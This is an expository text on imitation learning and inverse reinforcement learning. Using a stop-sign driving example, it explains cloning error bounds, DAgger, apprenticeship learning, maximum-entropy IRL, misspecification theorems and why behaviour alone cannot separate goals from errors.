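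The argument is short. Let a drive have $T$ steps, each costing between 0 and 1. Suppose that as long as the copy has stayed with the expert, it has a probability $\epsilon$ of choosing a different action at each step. A departure at the first step can at worst cost one point in all $T$ steps, a departure at the second step one point in the remaining $T-1$, and so on. The expected extra cost is at most $\epsilon\,(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1)$, which never exceeds $T^2\epsilon$. So if $C(\pi)$ is a policy's total cost,

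$$C(\hat\pi) \le C(\pi_E) + T^2\epsilon .$$

At 20 decisions a second, a one-minute drive has 1,200 steps. If the copy departs from the expert once in 10,000 decisions, it makes 0.12 errors a minute on average, but the bound on its extra loss is 144. For a two-minute drive, the bound is 576. These bounds describe the worst case, in which the copy never recovers from an error. Where a driver could correct a mistake within a few steps, each one does much less harm.

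DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), introduced by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, collects the missing examples. The expert drives first, and the program trains a policy on the recording. That policy then drives, and the expert states what they would have done in each situation it reached. The program adds these answers to the dataset, trains a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeats. Under suitable conditions, the bound becomes $C(\pi_E) + uT\epsilon$ plus a constant, where $\epsilon$ now measures disagreement with the expert in the situations that the learner's policies reach, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to $C$ if the expert takes over afterwards.

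DAgger worked well in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track from which the kart could fall. Plain cloning did not improve with more laps from the human player, because the laps were all alike and none showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds, each of which added one lap of about 1,000 examples.

The expert's cost $C(\pi_E)$ appears unchanged in both bounds. DAgger collects more labels from the same person, so at the stop sign it adds more examples of rolling through, including from speeds and positions missing from the original recordings. The copy then imitates the habit more reliably. A person labeling footage at a desk might conceivably mark the full stop they would have skipped on the road, but that improvement would come from the changed labels, not the algorithm. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*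 (2025) likewise warns that even perfect imitation of imperfect demonstrations can lead to poor performance.

Later work has qualified the case for DAgger. Foster and colleagues proved that plain cloning with the logarithmic penalty avoids quadratic growth if the expert always does the same thing in the same situation and the same network is used at every time step. DAgger and similar methods can't improve on that without further assumptions. For experts whose actions vary, as drivers' actions do at the stop sign, quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case, though not when mistakes are easy to recover from.

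These results assume that the network can represent the expert's policy. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that can't reproduce the expert everywhere, for instance because a robot sees or moves differently from a person. ("Misspecification" here means this mismatch, not a wrong behavioural model.) Some gap between learner and expert then remains however much data there is. Experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) suggest that such mismatches may be a better explanation than a shortage of data for why cloning errors grow over long tasks.

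Even without an obvious mismatch, more data doesn't guarantee a better copy. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, trained simulated robot arms on effectively unlimited demonstrations from programs that move somewhat like people. On two tasks, policies that chose a new action at every step failed almost completely, while policies that committed to 25 actions at a time did much better. In another experiment, a larger dataset from the same source gave slightly worse results than a smaller one. Park and Levine have no definite explanation for this. Their experiments didn't involve driving, but they show that the copying gap may persist in practice even where the simple theory predicts it will vanish.

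### Matching totals instead of actions

The method of Abbeel and Ng compares whole drives, using features such as collisions or time in the right lane. Let $\phi(s)$ be the list of feature values in situation $s$, and let

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big]$$

be the expected totals under a policy $\pi$, with later values discounted by $\gamma$. If the driver's reward is a weighted sum of the features, $R(s) = w\cdot\phi(s)$, then the policy's total reward is $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$. The algorithm looks for a policy whose totals lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of the expert's. When the weights $w$ have length at most 1,

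$$|w\cdot\mu(\hat\pi) - w\cdot\mu(\pi_E)| \le \|w\|\,\|\mu(\hat\pi)-\mu(\pi_E)\| \le \epsilon .$$

This holds for every such $w$, so the engineer doesn't need to know the weights or recover them correctly. The expert doesn't have to be optimal either, because the proof uses only the expert's totals. Inferring the weights from flawed driving is a separate problem. However, the guarantee depends on the choice of features. If none of them records whether the car stopped at the line, matching the totals doesn't guarantee that the copy will stop there.

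Because the bound is two-sided, the copy can't do much worse than the expert or much better. Abbeel and Ng showed this in a highway simulator, where one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles. In the "nasty" style, the goal was to hit as many cars as possible. The learned policy imitated this, scoring 0.133 on the collision feature compared with 0.117 for the demonstration.

Three years later, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, Syed and Schapire removed the upper limit by adding one piece of knowledge. The engineer has to know the sign of each feature, that is, whether more of it is better or worse. After flipping the harmful ones, all the weights are at least zero, and Syed and Schapire scale them to add up to 1. Their algorithm then seeks the policy with the greatest advantage over the expert under the least favourable weights:

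$$v^* = \max_{\pi}\,\min_{w}\,\big[w\cdot\mu(\pi) - w\cdot\mu(\pi_E)\big].$$

The least favourable choice of weights puts all the weight on the feature where the policy improves least on the expert, so $v^*$ is the largest improvement that a single policy can achieve on every feature at once. $v^*$ is never negative, and the learned policy earns at least the expert's reward plus $v^*$, minus a small error. The learned policy is therefore guaranteed to beat the expert when some policy is better on every feature by more than that error.

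In a driving simulator, Syed and Schapire tested their algorithm on a "bad" expert who drove slowly, hit other cars 2.23 times a second and often left the road. Abbeel and Ng's method copied all of this. Syed and Schapire's drove at medium speed, had no collisions and stayed on the road. It produced the same results with no expert, so in this test the improvement came from the engineer's knowledge of the signs, not the demonstrations. If the engineer is unsure of the signs and includes each feature together with its negative, $v^*$ falls to zero and the algorithm goes back to imitating the expert.

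This approach cannot improve on the drivers at the stop sign if the two features are full stops and time saved, both counted as good. The drivers stop on 20 percent of approaches and save time on the other 80. A policy that stops more often saves less time, so no policy is better on both features. The value of $v^*$ is therefore zero, and the algorithm returns a policy that stops exactly 20 percent of the time. To get a different answer, the engineer would have to decide in advance how many saved seconds a full stop is worth.

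## What goal an observer infers when the driver errs

Instead of deciding how many saved seconds a full stop is worth, an engineer can try to infer it from the recordings. The answer depends on the model of the driver's behaviour, and a wrong model can produce the reverse of what the driver wants.

### Two drivers with the same record

Take the noisily rational model with $\beta=1$, and treat each approach to the invented stop sign as a single choice with no later consequences. The value of an action is then just its reward, so

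$$\frac{P(\text{roll})}{P(\text{stop})} = \exp\big(R(\text{roll})-R(\text{stop})\big).$$

In the recordings this ratio is 0.8 to 0.2, or 4, so the observer infers that rolling through is worth $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ more than stopping. The maximum-entropy model with $\alpha=1$ gives the same answer, because the two models can differ only in how they value later choices, and here the driver makes only one choice.

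A machine that maximises this reward rolls through every time, even though the drivers stopped on a fifth of their approaches, because the model counts those stops as errors. Changing $\beta$ changes only the size of the inferred preference, which is 0.69 at $\beta=2$ and 2.77 at $\beta=0.5$. More recordings only make the observer more certain that rolling is better.

If the drivers did prefer to roll, this is the right conclusion. But imagine a driver who values a full stop at 1 more than rolling through, and who also has a habit of rolling that plays no part in the driver's goals. Write $b$ for the strength of the habit:

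$$\ln\frac{P(\text{roll})}{P(\text{stop})} = R(\text{roll})-R(\text{stop})+b = -1+2.39 = 1.39 .$$

This driver also rolls through on 80 percent of approaches, so the observer cannot tell the two drivers apart, however many such recordings it has. It again infers a preference of 1.39 for rolling, although this driver prefers stopping. By the driver's own reward function, the driver loses 0.8 per approach on average, while the machine meant to serve the driver's goals loses 1.

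A weaker habit distorts the inference less. With $b=0.5$ the driver stops 62 percent of the time, and the observer correctly infers that stopping is worth more than rolling, but puts the difference at 0.5, half its true size. This error matters when the machine has to weigh stopping against something else. If a passenger is late for a train and rolling gains 0.7 in value, stopping is still better under the driver's own goals, but rolling is better under the inferred ones.

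### The Pittsburgh taxi drivers

Maximum entropy IRL came out of an attempt to predict the routes of taxi drivers. In the 2008 version, Ziebart and colleagues gave every possible route $\zeta$ between two places a probability:

$$P(\zeta) = \frac{\exp(\theta\cdot f_\zeta)}{\sum_{\zeta'}\exp(\theta\cdot f_{\zeta'})} .$$

Here $f_\zeta$ lists the miles of each kind of road and the number of each kind of turn on the route. The unknown weights are $\theta$, and training adjusts them until the predicted totals match the recorded ones.

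*Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), a companion paper, shows why matching a driver's totals is not enough. If a driver covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month, the model should predict the same totals for the same trips. But a model could match them by avoiding interstates and bridges on all trips but one, and predicting 136 miles of driving in circles and all 12 bridge crossings on that trip. The formula above rules this out because it gives the most random set of routes that matches the totals.

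Some earlier methods looked for a reward function that made the recorded routes better than every alternative. There may be no such function if a driver misses a turning one day, or if the driver's reasons include something that isn't on the map, so the new method had to allow for noise. The companion paper cites earlier research in which only 35 percent of 2,517 routes, driven by 102 people, were the fastest according to a commercial route planner. The researchers attributed this to circumstances such as the time of day and to personal preference, so much of the "noise" may not be error. In a survey of 21 students who drove regularly, Ziebart and colleagues found that 11 liked exceeding the speed limit and five disliked it, so an observer who counted all speeding as error would be wrong about those 11.

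For the main study, 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh carried GPS recorders for 12 weeks and covered over 100,000 miles. The team matched the traces to a map of more than 300,000 road segments and divided them into about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30 percent as too short, too noisy or too circular, then trained the models on a fifth of the rest and tested them on the other 7,403. Each model received a trip's start and destination and predicted the route.

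| Model | Average share of distance matched | Trips matched over at least 90% of the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Earlier method that makes recorded routes the best | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Noisily rational, likeliest route | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Noisily rational, route with the lowest inferred cost | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The maximum-entropy model's lead was statistically significant on both measures, though it beat the noisily rational model by less than two points of distance. The results support using such a model in a navigation device. They are much weaker evidence that the weights describe what the drivers wanted, because a model can predict a habit while representing it as a preference. If the drivers kept to a familiar slow road without thinking, training would shift the weights to favor that kind of road, and the predictions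 would improve.

The study was also only a mild test of how well the model tolerates drivers' errors. The team chose taxi drivers because they know the city, and expected ordinary drivers to take less efficient routes. Discarding circular trips removed some of the most erratic driving, and the model considered only reasonably good routes as alternatives.

### Which errors each model tolerates

In 2023, Skalse and Abate worked out how far real behaviour can depart from each of the three common models before the inferred reward goes wrong, assuming unlimited data. They used two standards. The weaker one requires the inferred reward function to have the same optimal policies as the true one. The stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order, which matters when the best policy is unavailable.

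The optimal model tolerates no misspecification, even by the weaker standard. An observer who uses it assumes that the best actions are exactly the ones the driver has been seen taking. If the driver rolls through the junction once after a thousand full stops, the observer concludes that rolling is optimal too.

The noisily rational model does better. If every action has some chance of occurring, it recovers the right optimal policies exactly when the person takes the best actions most often in every situation. This is because, for any such set of action frequencies, there is a reward function that reproduces it, and under that function the most common action is the best one. At the stop sign, the inference is therefore right for any habit weaker than 1 and wrong for any stronger one.

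A clone that always takes the most likely action needs the same condition to be optimal. So on the roads where the recordings were made, this guarantee gives the engineer no better policy than copying the drivers' most common action in each situation. Skalse and Abate show that if actions start to have different effects, as when a road ices over, none of the three models can guarantee the right optimal policies, even if the model describes the driver perfectly. Extra knowledge about which rewards are plausible may help.

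By the stricter standard, the only error the noisily rational model tolerates is a wrong value of $\beta$. For example, a driver at the stop sign might have a third option, creeping over the line at walking pace, and value stopping at 2, creeping at 1 and rolling at 0. If habit makes the driver choose as if rolling were worth 1.5, stopping is still the most common choice, at about 51 percent, but the driver rolls 31 percent of the time and creeps 19 percent. The observer correctly infers that the driver values stopping most, but wrongly infers that the driver prefers rolling to creeping. A machine with this reward function would roll through when a truck is following too closely for a full stop, although the driver's own goals favour creeping.

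The maximum-entropy model likewise keeps the full ranking only if nothing but its weight $\alpha$ is wrong. Skalse and Abate found no simple description of the behaviour the model tolerates under the weaker standard. One complication is that a maximum-entropy driver may take a worse action more often than a better one, when actions are judged by reward alone, without the bonus for randomness. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes, two of which begin on the same road. Their model gives each route a probability of one third, so the driver starts on the shared road two times in three. If the third route, which doesn't use that road, is better by 0.2, the driver still starts on the shared road 62 percent of the time. An observer who applied the noisily rational model to this driver would conclude that the shared road leads to the better route.

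### Wrong assumptions about the driver's world

An observer must also assume how much the driver discounts later rewards and what outcome the driver expects from each action. Skalse and Abate prove that if either assumption is wrong, none of the three models is guaranteed to yield the right optimal policies, and they expect the same to hold for most other natural models.

If the driver and the observer discount future rewards differently, some rewards cancel out for the driver but not for the observer. Suppose a driver values a reward one step later at 0.9 of its present value, and the reward function gains 90 points for entering a side road and loses 100 for leaving it one step later. These changes are worth $90 - 0.9\times100 = 0$ to the driver, so the driving is the same with or without them. They are worth −5 to a machine observer that uses 0.95 instead, which may be enough to make it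 avoid the road. If the amounts were 900 and 1,000 points, they would be worth −50. The recordings don't limit how large these amounts can be.

False beliefs about the effects of actions cause a similar problem. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, describe a slippery grid on which someone who tries to move right may slide diagonally up or down. They construct two reward functions that both give 1 point on average for trying to go right on this grid, so an observer who watches someone there cannot tell which function that person has. On a grid where every move succeeds, one function rewards going right and the other rewards going left.

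The driver may also never have considered an option that the observer assumes was available. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they didn't notice the cheaper packet. A robot concludes that the shopper likes flashy packets. At the stop sign, perhaps a hedge hid the sign from 80 of the 100 drivers, so they never considered stopping. Their driving would then be no evidence of how they value a full stop. An observer who knew about the hedge would infer a strong preference for stopping from the same recordings, because all 20 drivers who saw the sign stopped.

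Freedman and colleagues prove that errors of this kind cancel out on average if the person would have chosen the same thing either way and the observer is as likely to assume too few options as too many. In the worst cases, though, the observer infers the opposite of the true reward. One simulated person considered only paths that ended at a marked goal, and so crossed lava that another path avoided. The robot acted on what it inferred and lost 0.67 points of true reward, where reaching the goal was worth 2.

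### How large the error can be

In the 2023 theorems, an inferred reward counts as wrong however small its difference from the true reward. In their 2024 analysis, Skalse and Abate measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. It is 0 if the two rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart, so an inferred reward at that distance from the true one is no better than one picked at random.

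On this scale, even the slightest error in the assumed discounting, or in the assumed effects of actions, can leave the inferred reward at a distance of 0.5 or more. Skalse and Abate prove that an arbitrarily small departure from the assumed behaviour can put the distance at or near 1 for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward, including both of the softer models.

At the stop sign, a driver who values stopping 0.01 more than rolling stops 50.25 percent of the time, only half a percentage point more often than a driver with the opposite preference. Skalse and Abate do not find this case very worrying by itself, since few people are so nearly indifferent. But opposite goals can still produce nearly the same behavior when the observer considers only reward functions of a fixed overall size, because amounts that cancel out, like the 90 and 100 points for the side road, can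 make up nearly all of that size.

These are worst cases. One problematic pair of reward functions is enough for a model to fail the test, even if the inference would work for nearly every goal a driver might have. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this and suggest that an observer could avoid some failures by restricting the candidate rewards, as long as the true reward stays among them.

### A bound on the error

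Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion, though they also began with a worst case. For any set of recordings with continuous actions, such as brake pressure, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is far from the inferred one, with a squared error of more than half the largest possible value. This person is strongly drawn to the exact actions in the recordings but not to nearly identical ones, like a driver who strongly prefers a brake pressure of 41.37 percent but has no special preference for 41.38. Hong and colleagues consider such people unlikely, which seems right for driving.

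Their main theorem excludes such people by assumption. Let $\theta^*$ be the true reward weights and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones. For each situation, the divergence between the person and the model is

$$D = \sum_a P_{\text{person}}(a)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{person}}(a)}{P_{\text{model}}(a)} ,$$

with both probabilities calculated for the true reward. It is 0 if the two agree. Averaging over the situations that the person meets, the theorem states that

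$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}[D] .$$

The number $c$ comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. The logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the unknown weights, must curve downwards everywhere at a rate of at least $c$. Roughly, once increasing a reward starts to make an action less likely, increasing it further cannot make the action more likely again, and behaviour must keep responding to the reward. Hong and colleagues think that many natural biases satisfy this assumption, but they give a simple exception. On a 3-by-3 grid, moving up is the best choice when the unknown reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

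For the driver with the strong habit, the bound is too loose to guarantee that the observer infers even the right direction. The only unknown is the value of a stop, which is truly 1 and which the observer puts at −1.39, so the squared error is about 5.7. Given the true reward, the observer's model predicts rolling 27 percent of the time, while the driver actually rolls 80 percent of the time, which gives a divergence of 0.61. If the observer's candidate values include −1.39, $c$ is at most 0.16, and the bound is at least 7.7. The error is within the bound, as the theorem requires, even though the inferred goal is the reverse of the true one. To guarantee the right direction, the bound would have to be below 1, which requires a divergence below about 0.08, so the theorem gives this guarantee only when the observer's model is already nearly right.

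Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that results from particular biases. If people misjudge what their actions lead to, it is at most

$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_P ,$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ the largest reward and $\Delta_P$ the largest total error in the believed probabilities. With two actions, rewards no larger than 1 and $\gamma=0.98$, the factor in front of $\Delta_P$ is 10,000. An error of 0.01 then allows a divergence of up to 100, when 0.61 was enough to reverse the goal at the stop sign. For short-sighted people, a similar formula allows a divergence of 67 if the true discount is 0.97 and the observer assumes 0.98. Actual errors may be far smaller, so the team measured them.

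### Tests with simulated and real people

The first tests used three grids of 8 by 4 squares, where a move went in the wrong direction 30 percent of the time. A distant goal gave a reward of 3 and a nearer waypoint gave 1, and the observer had to infer the goal's reward. Hong and colleagues simulated people who underestimated the chance of a slip, and others who cared too little about later rewards. In both cases, the error in the inferred reward grew at most in proportion to the divergence.

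The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's position from 10,000 recorded moments of flight. Some simulated pilots misjudged the power of the sideways thrusters, and others had not finished learning to fly.

Ten people then played a version with simpler controls. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off-centre. The team trained a clone on all the players' flights and used it as the true human policy. The team then gave the observer models that blended near-optimal flying with the clone in different proportions. The error in the inferred position shrank as the clone's share increased.

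These results make it less likely that small errors in a model usually ruin the inference. But the observer in each test knew everything about the task except one number, and the range of candidate answers was narrow. In the grids, the goal's value could only be between 1 and 4, so the observer could never conclude that the waypoint was worth more than the goal. That excludes the kind of reversal seen at the stop sign. In the test with real players, the model also moved in a straight line towards the policy that had produced the data, but a researcher improving a model of drivers doesn't know which changes would move it straight towards the drivers' policy.

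In their 2024 paper on sensitivity, Skalse and Abate criticise how Hong and colleagues measure error, because two reward functions can be numerically close but favour opposite policies. If one function values a stop at 0.05 and another at −0.05, the squared error is only 0.01, even though the first rewards stopping and the second penalises it. Skalse and Abate also object that the theorem assumes a single best-fitting reward function, which most real problems lack, and that log-concavity is hard to interpret.

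The two sets of theorems are compatible because the result of Hong and colleagues covers problems where every unknown clearly affects behaviour, while Skalse and Abate's failures involve unknowns that have little or no effect on it. In the side-road example, the added rewards of 90 and −100 don't change the driver's behaviour, so $c$ would have to be zero and the bound of Hong and colleagues would not apply. Which result is relevant to driving in practice depends on which kind of unknown matters there.

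### Which assumptions fit driving

Recordings of real driving contradict the strictly optimal model. The condition for the noisily rational model is more plausible, at least for basic control of the car. Most drivers keep to their lane and brake for obstacles nearly all the time, and their lapses probably vary from one occasion to the next, so the most common action in those situations is probably the best one by the driver's own standards.

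The condition is harder to defend for habits that many drivers share. Even where it holds, the size of an inferred preference can mislead. In the Austin footage, drivers failed to yield to 39.7 percent of pedestrians who appeared unhoused and to 12.7 percent of the others. An observer that assumes drivers are noisily rational, with $\beta=1$, would infer that they value yielding over driving on by 0.42 for the first group and 1.93 for the second. Drivers usually yielded to both groups. But if a passenger's hurry made driving on worth 1 more, a machine with these values would yield only to the second group. If part of the difference is unconscious bias, the machine would be treating that bias as a goal.

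Wrong assumptions about discounting probably matter less for steering and braking, whose consequences arrive within seconds, than for choices such as setting off late or driving while tired. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that most IRL research assumes a constant discount rate and indifference to risk, although behavioural research suggests that people often depart from both.

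Mistaken beliefs about danger are a more serious problem because they affect the penalty an observer infers for a crash. Under the noisily rational model with $\beta=1$, a driver who assigns a crash a penalty of 50 would almost never steer into an obstacle, and neither would one who assigns it 500. No dataset is large enough to distinguish them by their collisions. An observer therefore has to infer the penalty from choices that carry a small risk of a crash, such as rolling through a stop sign.

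What the observer infers from those choices depends on how likely the driver thought a crash was. Suppose the driver values the time saved by rolling through at 1, rates the harm of a crash at 5,000, and puts the chance of a crash at 1 in 10,000. Rolling through is then worth $1-0.5=0.5$ more to the driver than stopping. The true chance at this junction is 1 in 1,000, and the observer assumes that the driver knows it. To explain the same behaviour, the observer has to conclude that the driver rates the harm of a crash at only 500. A machine that plans with the true chance and the inferred harm rolls through for a supposed gain of 0.5, but by the driver's own values it loses an average of 4 each time.

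## Whether goals and errors can be told apart from behaviour alone

A driver who rates the harm of a crash at 5,000 but underestimates its probability can produce the same recordings as one who rates the harm at 500 and estimates the probability correctly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot separate goals from errors, however much of it is recorded, and argued that preferring the simpler explanation does not help.

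### A goal and a planner

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is the person's reward function and $p$ is a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes everything that affects how the person acts on their goals, such as skill, bias and false belief. A pair fits the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$.

Each of the three common behavioural models is a planner in this sense. IRL normally fixes the planner in advance and solves for the reward function, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann leave both unknown. They assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation and how the world responds, so it could learn nothing from further recordings.

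Every reward function is compatible with any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function it receives and produces that policy. For example, a driver who does 80 mph on a motorway with a 70 mph limit may love speed or hate it, since some planner leads to 80 mph for either goal.

Many of these pairs are absurd, but three of the absurd ones matter because they are so easy to construct.

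The indifferent planner with zero reward, $(p_\pi, 0)$, describes a driver who wants nothing. The driver drives at 80 purely out of routine and would do so whatever the goal. A machine that serves this driver has no basis for choosing one action over another.

The greedy planner $p_g$ always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Armstrong and Mindermann pair it with a reward function $R_\pi$ that gives 1 to whatever the driver does in each situation and 0 to everything else. Under the pair $(p_g, R_\pi)$, the driver wants to drive at exactly 80, brake late every time they do so, and drift out of lane every time they do so. No action counts as a mistake, so a machine that serves this driver copies every action, including the late braking and the drifting.

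Negating both parts gives $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$. This describes a driver who loses a point for every action they take, would lose nothing by acting differently, and always picks the worst option. A machine that serves this driver's goal may do anything the driver does not do, such as stopping in the fast lane.

Rawat and Rust give a similar construction for people whose actions vary. Under the maximum-entropy model with $\alpha=1$, the reward function $\log \pi(a\mid s)$, which contains no information beyond the policy itself, fits any policy perfectly. In the invented stop-sign data, where 80 of 100 drivers roll through, it assigns −0.22 to rolling and −1.61 to stopping. The difference is 1.39, the same preference that the noisily rational observer inferred.

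### Why the simplest explanation does not help

When many explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it.

Any pair that fits the driver already contains the driver's policy, because running the planner on the reward function produces it. No fitting pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy. But a programmer who has the policy can build any of the three degenerate pairs with a few more lines of code, for example by wrapping the policy in a planner that ignores its input. If $K$ is complexity and $c$ is the length of those extra lines, then

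$$K(\text{degenerate pair}) \le K(\text{simplest fitting pair}) + c .$$

An observer who prefers simple explanations thus has no reason to reject the absurd ones.

Simplicity also cannot distinguish a goal from its opposite. The speeding driver might want to arrive soon and unhurt, but underestimate how far a car travels while braking from 80. A driver who wants to arrive late and injured would behave in exactly the same way if their planner flipped the sign of any goal it received and then planned with the same misjudgement about braking. The two reversals cancel, since $-p(-R)=p(R)$ for a planner $p$ and goal $R$. The program describing this second driver is only slightly longer. On the podcast AXRP (2020), Daniel Filan raised a version of this problem with the researcher Rohin Shah, who agreed that perfect pursuit of one goal looks the same as perfect failure at its opposite unless the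 observer adds assumptions.

Other measures of simplicity do not remove the problem. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function fails because one of the two is trivial in each degenerate pair. Requiring both to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but it would still allow a pair that treats the driver as indifferent in some situations and greedy in the rest. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a proof that counting a program's running time as well as its length makes little difference.

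They suspect that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and where it applies. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would need many such details.

It is a theorem that every reward function fits any policy, and the three degenerate pairs can be shown to fit. The claims about simplicity hold only for a "reasonable" programming language, one in which operations such as negating a planner add little length to a program. How little is a matter of judgement, and someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the sensible pair, but ordinary languages probably meet the condition. The claim that the sensible pair is more complex than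 the degenerate ones is still an informal conjecture. The conclusion doesn't depend on it, because if it is false, the sensible pair is only as simple as the degenerate ones.

### More roads and the worst case

Recordings from more places would help if the observer knew the right behavioural model. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that, when the model is known, two environments are enough to determine the reward function up to a constant, provided that actions have sufficiently different effects in each. When the model is unknown, the ambiguity can remain however many environments are added. For example, added recordings might show the driver slowing down on an icy road. A driver who wants to avoid a crash would slow down, but so would a driver who wants to crash and reliably does the opposite of what would cause one.

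A machine that cannot rule out any reward function also cannot limit its possible regret very far. Armstrong and Mindermann take the following bound from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues. For any policy $\pi$ that the machine follows,

$$\max_{R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\max_{\pi',R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi',R).$$

So for some reward function, the machine's regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function. This follows from comparing a reward function with its negative. Whatever the machine gains under one it loses under the other, so its two regrets add up to the gap between the best and worst policies, and at least one of them is half that gap or more. At the stop sign, with rewards between −1 and 1, the largest possible regret is 2. A machine that always stops has a regret of 2 if the driver values rolling at 1 and stopping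 at −1. A machine that tosses a coin has a regret of 1 under both this goal and its opposite.

The bound concerns what is possible, however unlikely. Hardly anyone thinks that drivers secretly want to crash, and a machine that gave this goal a tiny probability would have far lower expected regret. But it could not learn that probability from driving behaviour alone.

### Assumptions about what counts as a mistake

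People judge one another's mistakes all the time and often agree. The follow-up post *normative assumptions regret* gives the example of anchoring, the influence of an irrelevant number on a judgement, which almost everyone regards as a bias rather than a value. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They call these "normative assumptions" and compare the need for them to David Hume's argument that facts about what is cannot establish what ought to be.

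Several methods already described rely on such assumptions. Syed and Schapire's engineer supplied one by stating which features of a drive were bad. The noisily rational model assumes that a person takes the best action more often than any other. Attempts to learn people's biases from data also need such assumptions.

*Normative assumptions need not be complex* argues that a simple assumption can single out a complicated reward function. Assuming that drivers do not want to crash is enough to exclude the driver with the reversed goal, but it does not settle whether someone driving at 80 wants to go that fast or has stopped watching the speedometer.

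Another post, *reward learning summary*, suggests favouring planners that would earn a high average reward across randomly chosen goals. This counts against the indifferent planner, which ignores its goal, and even more against one that always picks the worst action. However, a perfectly rational planner would score highest, and it fits any behaviour if the reward function rewards whatever the driver did. The criterion therefore makes the worst-action planner an unlikely explanation of a driver's behaviour, but still allows the conclusion that drivers never err.

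Asking drivers which of their habits are mistakes would supply further assumptions for telling goals from errors, but the answers might not be stable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite findings that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and that some people, after hearing an argument, changed their minds about which choice was rational. Even the order of questions can change what people report about their own values.

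Looking at how a person decides, as well as what they do, might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet at poker with a strong hand while her opponent Bob plays very confidently. Her call is consistent with two opposite goals. She may want to win money and be judging the odds from the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and take his confidence as a sign that he will win. If Alice were a computer program, someone who read the code and knew what the variables stood for could tell whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. For a human driver, someone would have to identify the corresponding parts of the brain.

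### Declaring how far each person falls short

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, limit the size of people's errors without modelling their cause. For each demonstrator $k$, the engineer declares a number $\epsilon_k$, the most reward that this person loses by not acting optimally. The method keeps every reward function $r$ that satisfies

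$$\max_{d}\; r\cdot d \;-\; r\cdot d_k \;\le\; \epsilon_k \qquad \text{for every } k .$$

Here $d_k$ lists how often demonstrator $k$ takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting less. The maximum is over all possible policies. The rewards are at least zero and add up to 1, which fixes their scale.

At the stop sign, the drivers fall short by 0.8 if a full stop is truly worth 1 and rolling through is worth 0. If the engineer correctly declares 0.8, every reward function remains possible, including the reverse of the true one. If the engineer is too optimistic and declares 0.4, the method caps the value of a stop at 0.75 and so excludes the truth. If the engineer then adds a careful driver who always stops, and declares a shortfall of zero for that driver, only reward functions that value stopping at least as much as rolling remain. The method now gets the direction right,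 but only because the engineer has declared that the careful driver is right, and all the declared bounds are normative assumptions of this kind.

Kim and colleagues prove that if the bounds are correct, adding demonstrators can only shrink the set of possible reward functions. They also show that the reward functions that make the truly optimal policy optimal can be recovered if the demonstrators' combined behaviour is close to optimal. Recovery is also possible when no demonstrator is close to optimal, provided that every seriously wrong reward function conflicts with some demonstrator whose declared bound leaves little slack. A reward function that values everything equally satisfies any bound, so choosing within the set requires a further rule. Kim and colleagues pick the one under which the demonstrators most outperform a policy that the engineer assumes to be worse.

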